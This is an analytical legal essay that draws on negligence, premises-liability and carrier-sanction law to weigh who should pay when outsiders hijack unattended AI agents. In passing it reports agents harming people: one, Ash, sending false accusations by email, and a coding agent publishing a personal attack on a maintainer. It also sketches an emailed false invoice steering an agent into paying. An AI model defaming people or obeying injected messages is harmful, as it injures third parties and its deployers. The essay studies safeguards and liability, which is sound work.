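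Hand acknowledged in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), seven years before *Carroll Towing*, that in practice nobody can put numbers on any of the three factors. He used the formula to organise a comparison. A judge can know that a storm makes a barge more likely to break away without knowing the odds. Similarly, a deployer can know that an agent that reads email from anyone is at greater risk than one that reads only its deployer's files.

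A rough idea of *P* is often enough, because a deployer can use the cost of a precaution to work out how much improvement would justify it. With £200,000 at stake, the £3,000 approval step pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of exploitation by more than 1.5 percentage points. Removing an unneeded permission might cost £50 of somebody's time, which is worthwhile if it prevents one exploitation in 4,000 years. A deployer whose agent has a public inbox would probably struggle to show that the true figure is lower than that.

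Expensive precautions can also be easy to judge. Suppose the chance in the worked example could be anything from 1% to 10%, and the two precautions reduce it in the same proportions as before. The watcher would save between £375 and £3,750 a year, far less than its £60,000 cost. The approval step would save between £1,500 and £15,000, so whether it is worth its cost depends on the true chance. This uncertainty matters more when the stakes are high. With £20 million at risk, the watcher is worth paying for only if the agent's original chance of exploitation is above 1.6%. Two honest experts could easily disagree about whether it is, and a court could not use the formula to decide between them.

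Another reply is that deployers are partly responsible for not knowing. They can test their agents, keep logs of suspicious messages and read the provider's warnings, while an injured stranger can do none of this. If courts excused every deployer who had no figures, they would reward deployers for not looking. This reply is persuasive for large companies, but less so for a person who runs one agent at home and could not interpret the results.

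### The Reasonable Agent Standard

If courts cannot estimate probabilities well, they could check for particular safeguards instead. Yao, of Stanford University, proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" of this kind, with four requirements aimed mainly at the companies that develop agents. Yao argues that courts could apply it by looking at the system's code, logs and interface, without judging the quality of its outputs.

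- Before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for confirmation. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences.
- When the agent gives advice that people may rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, the system checks from time to time that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.
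- Whoever controls the logging keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed. If the records are missing or selective, a court may draw conclusions against that party.

The first and third requirements are the most relevant to unattended agents. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already ask for permission before they run a command or connect to a network. Yao contrasts them with OpenClaw-style agents, for which a single permission prompt at setup does little once the agent is acting over time. An agent on OpenClaw's default schedule wakes about 2,000 times in six weeks. Whoever clicked "allow" on the first day had not seen any of the messages that strangers would later send it, and the agent's tools, memory and saved documents may have changed since then, as Ash's "constitution" did.

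Yao suggests permissions that expire and need renewal, limits on the number of actions an agent can take before it checks in, and interruptions when a task enters a sensitive area. A deployer could adopt some of these without waiting for the developer. For example, it might let an agent's access to the payment account expire every Friday. Renewing access would take a few minutes a week, and the expiry would limit how long a forgotten agent stays dangerous.

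Under the proposal, a user who knowingly switches an agent to autonomous mode takes on more of the responsibility, provided that the choice was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk, but the developer keeps some. For example, Yao says that allowing an agent to "send replies autonomously" should not count as permission to invent and send defamatory claims about somebody. In a similar incident in February 2026, a coding agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, without its operator reviewing the attack.

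None of Yao's four cases involves a hijacking, and the framework gives an odd result when applied to one. If the log shows no chain of steps from the user's goal to the harmful act, the framework treats the agent as having drifted from its task. The user is then not responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. When an outsider's email makes an agent pay a false invoice, the log may well show no connection with anything the user wanted. A user who gave the agent an open inbox and unlimited access to a bank account would therefore escape responsibility, although a spending limit would have prevented most of the loss. Elsewhere, Yao argues that granting blanket authority over payments is a reason to blame the person who granted it, which suggests a different answer.

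The standard also depends on judgements much like Hand's. Yao accepts that checks are burdensome and imperfect, and asks only for checks in proportion to foreseeable risks. Read literally, "affects third parties" covers every email an agent sends, and a deployer who had to confirm each one would no longer have an unattended agent. Someone still has to decide which messages need review, such as a public accusation but not a routine reply, by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the time a person needs to check.

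## Premises liability and crimes by intruders

American courts have spent more than fifty years deciding when a landlord, shop or hotel must pay for a crime someone else committed on its property. This body of law, known as premises liability, gives owners a duty to prevent such crimes and can make them liable when their only fault was failing to keep criminals out.

### From no duty to section 344

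Early American courts followed the English rule that landowners had no duty to protect visitors from criminals. According to Gordon and Brill's *The Expanding Role of Crime Prevention Through Environmental Design in Premises Liability* (1996), courts made exceptions for a few special relationships, such as between an innkeeper and a guest or a carrier and a passenger. In the mid-twentieth century, courts extended the exceptions to shops, restaurants and other businesses that invite the public in.

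The American Law Institute included a version of this duty in section 344 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* in 1965. A business that opens its land to the public must take reasonable care to discover whether third parties are harming visitors or are likely to, and must then warn the visitors or protect them. It therefore cannot avoid the duty by failing to look for danger. The section covers only physical harm. Under a comment to the section, the duty can arise from the "place or character" of the business as well as from its past experience, so a bar in a violent district might need to take precautions even if no fight has happened there.

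Landlords remained exempt for longer. In *Goldberg v. Housing Authority of Newark* (1962), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled 4–3 for a landlord. It reasoned that anyone can foresee crime almost anywhere, so a duty based on foreseeability alone would require every shop and factory to hire private police.

### *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue*

*Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Ave. Apartment Corp* (1970), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ended the exemption there. When Sarah Kline moved into the 585-unit apartment building in October 1959, a doorman stood at the main entrance around the clock, an employee watched the lobby from a desk, garage attendants could see everyone using the side entrance, and staff locked the remaining door at nine in the evening. By mid-1966 the doorman was gone, the desk was often empty, the side entrance was generally unguarded, and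 the last door often stayed unlocked all night. Crime in the building was rising, and Kline had asked the landlord's agent why nobody secured the building. On 17 November 1966, shortly after ten in the evening, someone attacked and robbed her in the hallway outside her apartment.

The court held that the landlord had a duty to protect her and had breached it. A tenant could fit a stronger lock to her own door, but only the landlord, and not the city's police, could guard the entrances or patrol the hallways. A landlord who had that power and knew of repeated crimes "certainly is no bystander", though not an insurer of the tenants' safety. The court thought *Goldberg* had confused foreseeable crimes with merely possible ones, and it limited the duty to attacks that were probable and predictable. It also compared the landlord to a car owner who leaves the key in the ignition.

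Kline's lease provided a second basis for the duty. Because she had rented an apartment in a guarded building, the landlord had to maintain the same relative degree of security as in 1959, but could do so by different means, such as replacing some of the staff with an intercom and automatic latch. The court accepted that rents would rise, but pointed out that unprotected tenants already suffer thefts and injuries and pay higher insurance premiums.

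Judge MacKinnon dissented, mainly on the facts. Of the 20 police reports from the building in the first ten months of 1966, only one described an assault and robbery, and most of the others concerned thefts. MacKinnon found no proof that the landlord knew about that assault, or that Kline's attacker came from outside the building. The majority replied that the landlord had conceded at trial that the crimes in Kline's complaint had taken place. MacKinnon also considered the majority's standard vague, and predicted that landlords would respond by excluding liability in their leases, leaving tenants with less protection than before.

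*The Politics of Torts* (Zacharias, 1986) describes heavy criticism of *Kline*. Some courts rejected the decision outright, and others treated it as a special case about leases or innkeepers. By 1996, however, most American jurisdictions recognised a landlord's duty to tenants, according to Gordon and Brill. The dispute then shifted to how much past crime an owner must know about before the next crime counts as foreseeable, the question that had divided the judges in *Kline*.

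### One robbery under three tests

The Supreme Court of Louisiana set out the main tests in *Posecai v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (1999). Shirley Posecai left a Sam's Wholesale Club in Kenner, near New Orleans, at about 7:20 pm on 20 July 1995, while it was still light. A man hiding under her car grabbed her ankle, pointed a gun at her and took jewellery worth nearly $19,000. The store's guard was inside protecting the cash office and could not see the car park.

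Her expert found three earlier robberies or similar offences on the store's land in six and a half years. The victims were a delivery driver robbed while asleep in his truck behind the store at 12:45 a.m. in 1989, a person mugged in the car park in 1992, and an employee whose purse was snatched in 1994, apparently by her husband. Over the same period, 13 other businesses on the block had 83 such offences, and the police regarded the subdivision behind the store as a high-crime area.

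Under the *prior similar incidents* test, courts look for earlier crimes on or near the property and consider how recent, frequent and similar they were. Only the 1992 mugging, three years earlier, closely resembles what happened to Posecai, and it would probably not be enough. A court that also counted crimes at neighbouring businesses might decide the other way. Judges adopted this test for its certainty, but according to Gordon and Brill it led to inconsistent decisions. Idaho's Supreme Court called it a "one free rape rule", because the first victim at any property could not win.

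Texas courts have applied a test of this kind strictly. ASIS International's *Behind the Facade* describes a case in which a jury awarded $6.5 million to the family of a man named Gutierrez, who was shot four times at a shopping centre. The Supreme Court of Texas overturned the award because earlier robberies there did not resemble his sudden killing.

Under the *totality of the circumstances* test, which most states had adopted by the 1990s, courts consider past crimes on the property along with the neighbourhood, the layout and lighting, and the nature of the business. Posecai has a much better case under this test because the 83 offences on the block count in her favour, as does a 1994 Wal-Mart survey which found that most crimes against its customers and employees nationally took place in car parks. Critics say that the test makes any business in a high-crime area responsible for protecting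 its customers.

The *balancing* test compares the foreseeability and gravity of the harm with the burden of preventing it. Louisiana adopted this test in *Posecai*, following California and Tennessee. A duty to post guards requires a very high degree of foreseeability, which rarely exists without a history of crime on the property. A lower degree may justify requiring cameras, better lighting or trimmed shrubs. The court decided that one comparable robbery among so many customers indicated a very low risk, so Sam's did not have to provide even these cheaper measures, and Posecai lost the $28,968 that the trial judge had awarded her.

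Changing the facts slightly shows where the tests give different results. The results for the two invented stores are estimates because judges apply each test differently.

| Facts | Prior similar incidents | Totality of the circumstances | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual store | Probably no duty | Arguable duty | No duty, as the court held |
| A new store on the same block, with no history | No duty, unless the court counts neighbours' crimes | Arguable duty | No duty to post guards, perhaps a duty to light the car park |
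| The same store after five muggings of customers in the past year | Duty | Duty | Duty to take cheaper measures, perhaps also to post guards |

Different tests can lead to the same result. Justice Johnson, who preferred the totality test, agreed that Sam's had no duty to patrol the car park. Justice Lemmon relied on section 344 and thought the store had acted reasonably, at least in daylight.

The balancing test resembles Learned Hand's formula, but Hand used his to decide whether an owner had been careless, which is usually a question for the jury. In *Posecai*, the judges used the test to decide whether there was a duty at all. This helps businesses because a judge can dismiss a weak claim before they have to pay for a trial or risk a large verdict.

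### The $43 million verdict against CVS

In 2012 a robber shot James Carmichael as he sat in his car outside a CVS pharmacy in Atlanta. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *CVS Pharmacy, LLC v. Carmichael*, employees had repeatedly asked the head office for security guards and had reported at least three violent crimes in the previous two years. They also testified that the car park was poorly lit and felt unsafe.

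The jury valued Carmichael's losses at $45 million. Law360's *How Ga. Hopes To Leash Injury Suits And Litigation Funders* reports that the jury put 95% of the blame on CVS and 5% on Carmichael, which left CVS owing $42.75 million. The jury assigned no blame to the gunman, whom the police never identified. *Insurers For High Crime Areas on Notice After Georgia Court Affirms $43M* (Rabb, 2021) reports that the verdict was one of three of this size in Georgia within two years. A man shot outside a Kroger grocery store on the same street won almost $70 million, and the estate of a man killed outside an Atlanta convenience store won $52 million (Carrier Management, 2021).

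The Supreme Court of Georgia upheld the CVS verdict in June 2023. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Georgia Supreme Court Issues an Important Decision on Negligent Security Claims* (2023) explains that the court adopted the totality test. According to BCLP's *Georgia Supreme Court Takes Aim at Premises Liability and Apportionment*, earlier crimes at the property remain important evidence, but a claimant no longer has to prove any.

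CVS might well have lost under a stricter test, since its own staff had reported violent crimes. The size of the award is harder to justify, because when a jury assigns fault only to the business and the victim, a company that should have hired a guard pays almost as much as if it had committed the shooting itself. Louisiana's courts also had trouble dividing fault between a business and a criminal. In Posecai, the trial judge assigned 75% of the fault to Sam's and 25% to the robber, and the appeal court raised the store's share to 100% before the state's supreme court dismissed the claim.

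### Georgia's 2025 reform

On 21 April 2025, Governor Brian Kemp signed a law limiting these suits, arguing that businesses could no longer afford liability insurance. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Georgia Tort Reform Laws Bring Significant Changes* describes the law as a response to the state supreme court's decisions and to very large verdicts.

Under the Georgia General Assembly's *SB 68*, a customer who sues a property owner over a crime must prove that the owner could reasonably have foreseen it. The customer can show this by proving that the owner had a specific, credible warning of an imminent attack, knew of the attacker's record, or actually knew of substantially similar crimes on the property, next door or within 500 yards. The customer must also prove that the attacker exploited a physical condition of the property that the owner knew about and that made crime there substantially more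 likely than in the surrounding area. Finally, the customer must prove that the owner failed to take ordinary care to correct the condition and that this failure led to the injury.

Posecai would almost certainly lose under this law. The 83 offences at neighbouring businesses would count only if Sam's had known about them. They would also weaken her case, because they average about six per business, compared with three at Sam's, which suggests that its car park was safer than its surroundings. Carmichael would have a better chance because staff had told CVS about violent crimes and the bad lighting.

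But Carmichael would probably receive much less. The jury must now assign a reasonable share of the fault to the criminal, and the law presumes that a division is unreasonable if it gives the criminal less fault than everyone who committed no crime combined. Unless Carmichael could rebut that presumption, the gunman would bear at least half of the fault and CVS would owe at most $22.5 million. Carmichael could not collect the rest, because nobody found the gunman.

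A drawback of requiring actual knowledge is that an owner who collects crime reports will know more, and may therefore be liable more often, than one who never asks. Section 344 avoids this by requiring owners to take reasonable care to discover danger. SB 68 also protects an owner who receives a warning of an imminent attack and calls the emergency number, even if the owner does nothing else.

In Security Management's *Georgia Enacts Law Designed to Limit Negligent Security Lawsuits*, two lawyers disagree about the law's practical effect. Eddie Sorrells, who runs a security company, expects clearer rules to encourage businesses to invest in risk assessments, patrols and cameras. Michael Haggard, who represents victims, expects businesses to choose less security to save money. Haggard says he has never sued a business that could produce a proper crime analysis and a working security plan,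 because he would not take such a case. Both have a commercial interest in the answer, and neither offers figures.

### Presumptions for owners who take listed steps

Legislators can also tell owners in advance which precautions will protect them from liability, as Florida has done for convenience stores since 1999. Under the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024), a store that substantially implements a list of security measures gains a presumption against liability for crimes that outsiders commit on the premises.

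Under the list in the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023), a store must have a security camera, a silent alarm, a drop safe, a car park lit to at least two foot-candles, windows that give a clear view of the till, and height markers at the entrance. It must also post a notice saying that the till holds $50 or less, and limit its cash after 11 p.m. Every convenience store in the state must already take these measures, so the presumption rewards owners for obeying the law.

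Within 30 days of a court finding that a robbery, murder or similar crime took place at a store, Florida also requires the owner to add at least one overnight measure: a second employee, a guard, a bullet-resistant enclosure, serving customers through a hatch, or closing from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. The basic list therefore gives even the first victim some protection, and past incidents determine only whether a store needs expensive measures as well. This is similar to the balancing test in *Posecai*, except that the owner knows which measures are required before anyone sues.

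In 2023 Florida created a similar presumption for owners of apartment buildings with at least five units. To qualify, owners need cameras at the entrances that keep footage for 30 days, lighting from dusk until dawn, deadbolts at least an inch long, and peepholes or windows at the doors. They also need employee safety training and a security assessment done by the police or a qualified specialist within the past three years. Unlike the rules for convenience stores, these requirements do not become stricter after a serious crime. A bill described in LegiPlex's *Florida 2026 Regular Session* would have removed the presumption from buildings with two or more reported serious crimes in the previous two years.

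Some Georgia senators proposed a presumption of this kind in February 2025, according to BillTrack50, but the state enacted SB 68 instead. A list gives owners more certainty than any of the foreseeability tests, but an owner can comply with every item and still ignore an obvious danger, such as a broken gate that is not on the list. A victim could argue this under a presumption, but not under complete immunity.

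### Whether lawsuits reduced crime

Supporters of premises liability have long argued that it makes the public safer. The criminologist John Eck found no data to support or refute this argument. *Do Premises Liability Suits Promote Business Crime Prevention?* (Eck, 1997) instead compares three models of how victims' lawyers and business owners might behave.

In the first model, the threat of a lawsuit makes owners bear the cost of crime on their property, so they invest in prevention until further spending would not be worthwhile. In the second, the risk of being sued depends on how much money the owner has. The third takes account of all the circumstances, much as courts do under the totality test. All three predict that businesses will spend somewhat more on preventing crime, but only one predicts that the public will be safer.

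More spending on security may not reduce crime, because it may go to the wrong places. If lawyers mainly sue wealthy companies, a pharmacy chain will hire guards, while the owner of a run-down motel with more crime and no money will do nothing. The Georgia verdicts against CVS and Kroger fit that pattern, though two verdicts don't establish it. Insurance further weakens owners' incentive to prevent crime, unless insurers charge careless owners more or refuse to cover them.

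Security measures may also displace crime. Zacharias expected them to deter some criminals and send others to different neighbourhoods, and thought that nobody could predict or quantify the overall effect. Gordon and Brill's study describes two men who had recently left prison, robbed a convenience store and killed three people. One of them later said that he had looked for the "right store" and rejected several because they were brightly lit, had the till near the front and had no posters blocking the windows. Good design evidently protected those stores, but the men committed the crime at a store with worse design.

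National crime figures cannot show whether holding owners liable reduces crime. Violent crime in the United States fell sharply in the 1990s, when most states already held owners liable, but many other things changed too. A better test would compare crime at similar properties in states that changed their law and states that did not, before and after the change. Researchers could use the reforms in Florida and Georgia for this comparison, provided they also count crimes at nearby properties to check whether crime merely moved.

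### Police pressure on owners in San Diego and Oakland

Better evidence exists for a different way of making owners responsible. In San Diego in the 1990s, Eck and Julie Wartell, a crime analyst, randomly assigned 121 rental properties where the police had recently acted against drug dealing to three groups. The police took no further action on the first group. They sent owners in the second a letter that described the problem and offered help, and they required owners in the third to meet a detective, under threat of legal action to close the property as a nuisance. The meetings reduced reported crime by nearly 60% within six months, while the letters had a much weaker effect.

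Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues tested a larger programme in Oakland, California, called Beat Health. Police officers visited properties with drug problems, sent in housing and fire inspectors, and pressed owners to make repairs and control access. If an owner refused, they could go to court. The researchers randomly assigned 50 street blocks to Beat Health and 50 to ordinary police patrols. The programme lasted five and a half months, and in the following year, calls to the police about drugs had fallen by about 7% on the Beat Health blocks and risen by about 55% on the others, compared with before the programme. The researchers found no clear effect on other kinds of crime.

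Both experiments assigned properties at random, which is good reason to think that pressure on owners caused the improvement. They are weaker evidence that lawsuits by victims would have the same effect. The San Diego owners faced a detective who knew their address, told them what was wrong and threatened action if they didn't fix it. A shop owner worried about a lawsuit, by contrast, knows only that a crime may happen one day, that the victim may sue, and that a jury may later decide what the shop should have done. The difference in results between the letter and the meeting suggests that owners respond more to an immediate, credible threat than to information alone.

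Neither experiment shows that crime fell across the city. A landlord can evict a drug dealer, but the dealer may keep dealing from another building.

### Evictions in Milwaukee

Pressure on owners can also harm the people it is meant to protect. A Milwaukee ordinance let the police declare a property a nuisance after three or more calls within 30 days. The landlord then had to propose a remedy or risk paying for further police visits. In 2013, the sociologists Matthew Desmond and Nicol Valdez published a study of every citation the police issued under the ordinance in 2008 and 2009.

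Nearly a third of the citations arose from domestic violence. In most of these cases the landlord evicted the tenant who had called for help, or threatened to evict her if she called again. This was a rational response, because the ordinance counted calls without distinguishing the person causing the trouble from the person reporting it. Properties in Black neighbourhoods were also much more likely to receive a citation than comparable properties in white ones.

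These findings also raise a doubt about the results in California, since reported crime and calls to the police depend on people's willingness to report. If landlords in Oakland discouraged tenants from calling, the figures would have improved even if the dealing had continued. Nothing in the Oakland results shows that this happened, and owners there had to satisfy inspectors as well as reduce calls. But a study of any similar duty needs a measure of harm that the people under the duty cannot suppress.

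### From hallways to agents

The argument from control in *Kline* applies well to the deployer of an AI agent. Customers cannot change the permissions of a company's agent or inspect its memory, just as the tenants could not guard the entrances to their building. The police cannot monitor an agent's inbox any more than they can patrol the corridors of an apartment building. The deployer can do all three, but it shares control with the provider, unlike the landlord in *Kline*, who did not share control with the architect.

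Kline's argument about declining security could also apply to agents. A company might have an employee approve every payment an agent makes, advertise the service as supervised, and later remove the employee to save money. Customers who signed up for the supervised service could argue that the company had to maintain an equivalent level of protection, even if it replaced the employee with something cheaper.

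Past incidents are harder to use with agents. A mugging victim usually knows about the crime, but an outsider can read an agent's mail for months without anyone noticing. A deployer that keeps poor logs may honestly report no past incidents, and under a rule like Georgia's it would be safer from lawsuits than one that monitors its agent carefully. Section 344 is a better model here than Georgia's rule.

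Courts would also have to rethink which incidents count as nearby. SB 68 uses a radius of 500 yards because robbers work in particular districts, but distance hardly matters to someone attacking an agent over the internet. An attack on one company's agent is more relevant to a company on another continent that uses the same model, add-ons and permissions than to the company next door. A court could count attacks on such similar agents as nearby incidents. Public reports of an attack on one would then help show that an attack on the others was foreseeable, and the first person harmed through a newly deployed agent would not automatically lose.

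Legislators who adapted Florida's lists for agents would need to revise them more often, because outsiders can change their methods against agents within weeks, whereas an inch-long deadbolt stays about as effective against burglars for decades. The rule that a serious crime triggers stronger measures would be easier to adapt. For example, a deployer whose agent had been hijacked might have to require approval for the agent's payments until it had gone a set period without another incident. This leaves open whether complying with such a list should give a deployer a safe harbour from liability.

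Milwaukee's experience is a warning about any duty that depends on the number of reports. If a regulator penalised deployers for each reported hijacking, some would stop looking for hijackings or close the accounts of customers who complained. The regulator could reduce this risk by penalising failures to report more heavily than the hijackings.

The largest difference concerns the victims. The court in *Kline* explained that innkeepers, carriers, employers and landlords owe protection to people who have come under their control and are therefore less able to protect themselves. A company's customers are in a similar position when they entrust it with their data. But the person the agent Ash falsely accused by email had not entered anything that Ash's owner controlled. SB 68 rules out negligent-security claims by anyone injured off the premises, and section 344 protects only people who come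 onto the land.

Some courts have broadened the group of people a business must protect. In a decision citing *Posecai*, the Louisiana Court of Appeal (2025) held that a merchant's duty extends to everyone whose safety its operation foreseeably affects, including police officers it calls to the premises. That wording could cover strangers harmed by an agent, but the officers came at the merchant's request and the duty concerned their physical safety. A court would have to extend the principle well beyond land to protect a stranger whose reputation or savings an agent damages from a distance.

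## Carrier sanctions and stowaways

Many governments penalise transport companies for bringing in people who have no permission to enter. These carrier sanctions are usually civil penalties, which are paid to the state and do not require a criminal conviction. The most common is a fine on an airline or ferry company for each passenger who arrives without a valid passport or visa. Britain also fines hauliers and their drivers when officers find stowaways in a lorry.

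The deployer of an unattended agent is more like a haulier than an airline. An airline can check each passenger's passport, but a stowaway typically climbs into a parked lorry while nobody is watching, and the driver may not find out until the lorry is in England. The comparison is imperfect because a stowaway does not change where the lorry goes, whereas an outsider who exploits an agent changes what it does. Many stowaways are also escaping danger, unlike most people who hijack agents.

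### Airlines and passengers without papers

Britain's Immigration (Carriers' Liability) Act 1987 charged airlines and shipping companies £1,000 for each passenger who arrived without proper documents, and the government doubled the charge in 1991. The current guidance, UK Visas and Immigration's *Document checks and charges for carriers* (2007, last updated September 2026), also covers rail operators.

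The European Union requires its members to have similar penalties. Under a 2001 directive, each country can choose a maximum fine of at least €5,000 per passenger, a minimum fine of at least €3,000 per passenger, or a maximum fine of at least €500,000 per infringement, regardless of the number of passengers.

In *The Privatisation of Immigration Control through Carrier Sanctions* (2015), the legal scholar Sophie Scholten studied how such fines worked in the Netherlands and Britain. Airline staff took on part of the work of border officers, and the two governments supported them with training and advice as well as threatening fines. Her study covers how companies and officials dealt with each other, so it does not show how many arrivals the fines prevented.

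Some European governments have agreed to reduce airlines' fines, or waive them for a small number of cases, in return for approved checks. Britain's version, called Approved Gate Check status, addresses the problem of passengers who show a passport at the gate and destroy it during the flight. An airline with a record of careful checks can avoid some of the charges for passengers who arrive without documents, so the fine depends partly on the airline's conduct and not only on who arrives.

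### Refugees at the departure gate

The main moral objection to these fines is that they stop refugees from reaching safety. Someone whose government is persecuting them may be unable to get a passport, and few countries issue visas for the purpose of claiming asylum. An airline that carries such a person risks a fine, but it usually pays nothing for wrongly turning them away. Airline staff with no training in refugee law make the decision, and the passenger has no practical way to appeal.

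Governments reply that the 1951 Refugee Convention does not give anyone a right to travel to the country of their choice, and that people can seek protection closer to home or through resettlement programmes. They also point out that airlines check documents and do not judge asylum claims. Some countries cancel the fine if the passenger has a good claim. France, for instance, fines a carrier for bringing an asylum seeker only if the claim is manifestly unfounded.

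Airlines can still have a financial reason to refuse refugees even if the government later cancels the fines for carrying them. Suppose an airline earns £100 from a seat and faces a £2,000 charge, which the government will cancel if the passenger proves to be a refugee. Even if the staff are 90% sure that the government will cancel the charge, the expected charge is £200, twice what the seat earns. An airline that cared only about money would refuse the passenger. Nobody knows how many refugees airlines have turned away for this reason.

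The government has also defended fines as protecting the travellers themselves. *An inspection of the Border Force operation* (Bolt, 2025), a report by Britain's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, quotes an official assessment that tougher lorry fines might lead vulnerable people to decide against a dangerous journey and claim asylum in a safe country instead. The fines would benefit people who gave up the journey, but would make those who switched to a more dangerous route less safe.

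A strict fine on deployers could have a similar but milder effect. A housing company that was fined for every hijacking might set its agent to ignore all unfamiliar senders. This would help the company avoid fines, but it could endanger a new tenant whose report of a gas leak was ignored.

### The £2,000 penalty of 2000

The fines on hauliers grew out of the fines on airlines. The Court of Appeal's *International Transport Roth GmbH & Ors v Secretary of State* (2002) gives the official history. Officers found fewer than 500 stowaways in 1992, more than 4,000 in 1997 and 16,522 in 1999. Lord Justice Simon Brown attributed the rise to the airline fines, which had made it hard to reach Britain openly without papers and so drove people to hide in freight vehicles.

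Parliament responded with Part II of the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999, which introduced a fixed penalty of £2,000 for each stowaway. The vehicle's owner, hirer and driver could all be liable, whether or not they knew anyone was on board. The scheme began at Dover on 3 April 2000 and covered the rest of the country from 3 July.

A haulier or driver could escape the penalty by proving duress, meaning that somebody had forced them to carry the stowaway. The more common defence had three parts, and the carrier had to prove all of them:

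- The carrier did not know that a stowaway was on board and had no reasonable grounds for suspecting it.
- An effective system for keeping stowaways out was in operation for that vehicle.
- The people responsible for the system had operated it properly on that journey.

Whether a system was effective depended partly on an official code of practice. The High Court judge who first heard the *Roth* case said that most of the code's requirements were common-sense steps that a responsible haulier would take anyway to protect the load.

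The defence made the scheme resemble negligence law with the burden of proof reversed. Under a similar rule, a deployer would have to show that its permissions, checks and logs were adequate and were working on the day of the attack.

### Why the fixed penalty was unfair

About 50 drivers and haulage companies challenged the scheme. By June 2001 the government had issued 988 penalty notices covering 5,433 stowaways and had detained 249 vehicles. The average penalty was about £12,000, because stowaways often travelled in groups of about six. One person had agreed to pay off £6,000 at £40 a month, which would take twelve and a half years.

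In February 2002, the Court of Appeal ruled by two to one that the scheme was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Simon Brown found three features harsh in combination. The carrier had to prove its innocence. The penalty was fixed, so officials could not reduce it for a driver who was only slightly careless, who had helped the police or who was poor. Officials could also hold the lorry until somebody paid or gave security, and a blameless owner could get compensation only if the government had acted unreasonably.

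Simon Brown did not object to the burden of proof by itself. Only drivers know what they suspected, and a haulier is much better placed than an immigration officer to show how it secures its vehicles. Deployers are in a similar position, since someone harmed when a third party exploits an agent can seldom see the agent's settings or logs.

He objected mainly to a large fixed penalty that no independent court could adjust. He imagined an owner-driver of modest means who checks his lorry with proper care but keeps no written record, and then discovers six stowaways and reports them himself. The missing record breaches the code, even though it did not help anyone get in. The driver owes £12,000, and the government may eventually sell his lorry to recover it.

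The government pointed out that the High Court had upheld the fines on airlines in an earlier case. Simon Brown thought the airline rules were fairer. Airlines were better able to pay, and the government did not hold their aircraft while it decided whether they were liable. They had to check documents only once, at boarding, while a lorry driver had to keep checking the vehicle and its load all the way to Britain. No other EU country had a comparable scheme for hauliers.

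He accepted that softening the scheme would make it less effective, but he thought even an important public aim could not justify an excessive burden on individuals. The point applies to deployers with little money. A £12,000 fine for a hijacking would matter little to a bank, but it could ruin a self-employed bookkeeper whose agent had made the same mistake.

### The changes of 2002 and 2023

The ruling left the scheme in force, because a British court can only declare an Act incompatible with the Convention and leave Parliament to change it. Parliament changed it later in 2002, making the £2,000 penalty a maximum for each responsible person, with a ceiling of £4,000 per stowaway. Officials had to follow a code when they set the amount. Carriers gained a right of appeal to a county court and kept the effective-system defence.

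By 2022 the government had concluded that the scheme was not doing enough to make drivers secure their vehicles. Its new rules took effect on 13 February 2023, and the Home Office's *Level of penalty* (2023) sets out the amounts. The maximum rose to £10,000 per stowaway for each responsible person, so a driver and an owner could together owe £20,000 for one stowaway. The penalty for a first incident normally starts at £6,000.

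A second penalty applies to goods vehicles that are not properly secured, even if they carry no stowaways, so a driver can be liable for a missing lock alone. The penalty starts at £1,500 and rises to a maximum of £6,000 for someone with two or more such penalties in the previous five years. The equivalent for agents would be a fine for leaving an agent with an open inbox and unlimited payment powers, whether or not an outsider had found it.

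The government also abolished the effective-system defence, leaving duress as the only defence. Taking care now reduced the penalty instead of removing it. A driver who had followed all the rules received 50% off the starting amount, as did an owner who was not on the journey but had acted to ensure that the vehicle met the rules. Owners could get another 50% by joining an accreditation scheme, which is free but requires evidence of security devices, driver training and completed checklists.

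The two discounts add up, so a careful, accredited owner paid nothing on its own account but could still have to pay its driver's penalty. In one of the Home Office's examples, officers find eight stowaways in a lorry with a large cut in its roof. The driver's records do not show a check of the roof, or of the load after the last two stops, and the driver owes £48,000. The owner did everything required and has a penalty of £0, but is jointly liable for the driver's penalty.

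### Whether the fines reduced the number of stowaways

The most favourable evidence comes from the scheme's first year. Officers at Dover discovered 1,470 stowaways in March 2000, the month before the scheme began, and 588 in April 2001. Discoveries fell by 60% even though officers had become better at detecting stowaways. Simon Brown called the scheme "highly effective".

The timing fits, but a comparison of two single months is weak evidence. In June 2000, officers at Dover found the bodies of 58 Chinese people who had suffocated in a lorry, and news of those deaths may have discouraged others. Some people also switched to trains, which the Dover figures would not show. Because the scheme reached Dover three months before the rest of the country, a better test would compare Dover with other ports during those months.

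Detections at the British border controls in northern France fell from over 56,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 in 2024. They had already roughly halved, to just over 28,000, by the financial year 2017–18, during a period without fines. An inspection in 2018 described the system as "broken" and found that the Home Office had imposed no penalties since July 2016.

Drivers may have kept taking care because they still expected to be fined. Officers continued to refer cases, and the Home Office later worked through a backlog of almost 5,000. But other changes explain the timing better. In October 2016, the French authorities cleared the large migrant camp at Calais known as the Jungle, and monthly detections then fell sharply. Britain and France had also paid for miles of fencing and better searches around the ports. During the COVID-19 pandemic, stowaways had less ferry traffic to hide in.

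The effect of the higher fines of 2023 is also unclear, because the number of stowaway cases referred for penalties has fluctuated widely. Bolt reports that officers referred 359 cases in March 2022 and 103 in July 2023. They referred 349 in November 2023, nine months after the new fines took effect, but the number had fallen to 112 by August 2024.

Fines could still have made drivers more careful. Managers of the scheme told inspectors that the new law had raised security standards. An earlier inspection, in 2015 and 2016, found that British drivers were less likely than foreign ones to be penalised or prosecuted, which suggested that the British drivers knew the rules better and took more care. The scheme plausibly led to better locks, which should keep out some stowaways, but nobody has separated the effect of the locks from that of the fences, the dogs and the camp clearance.

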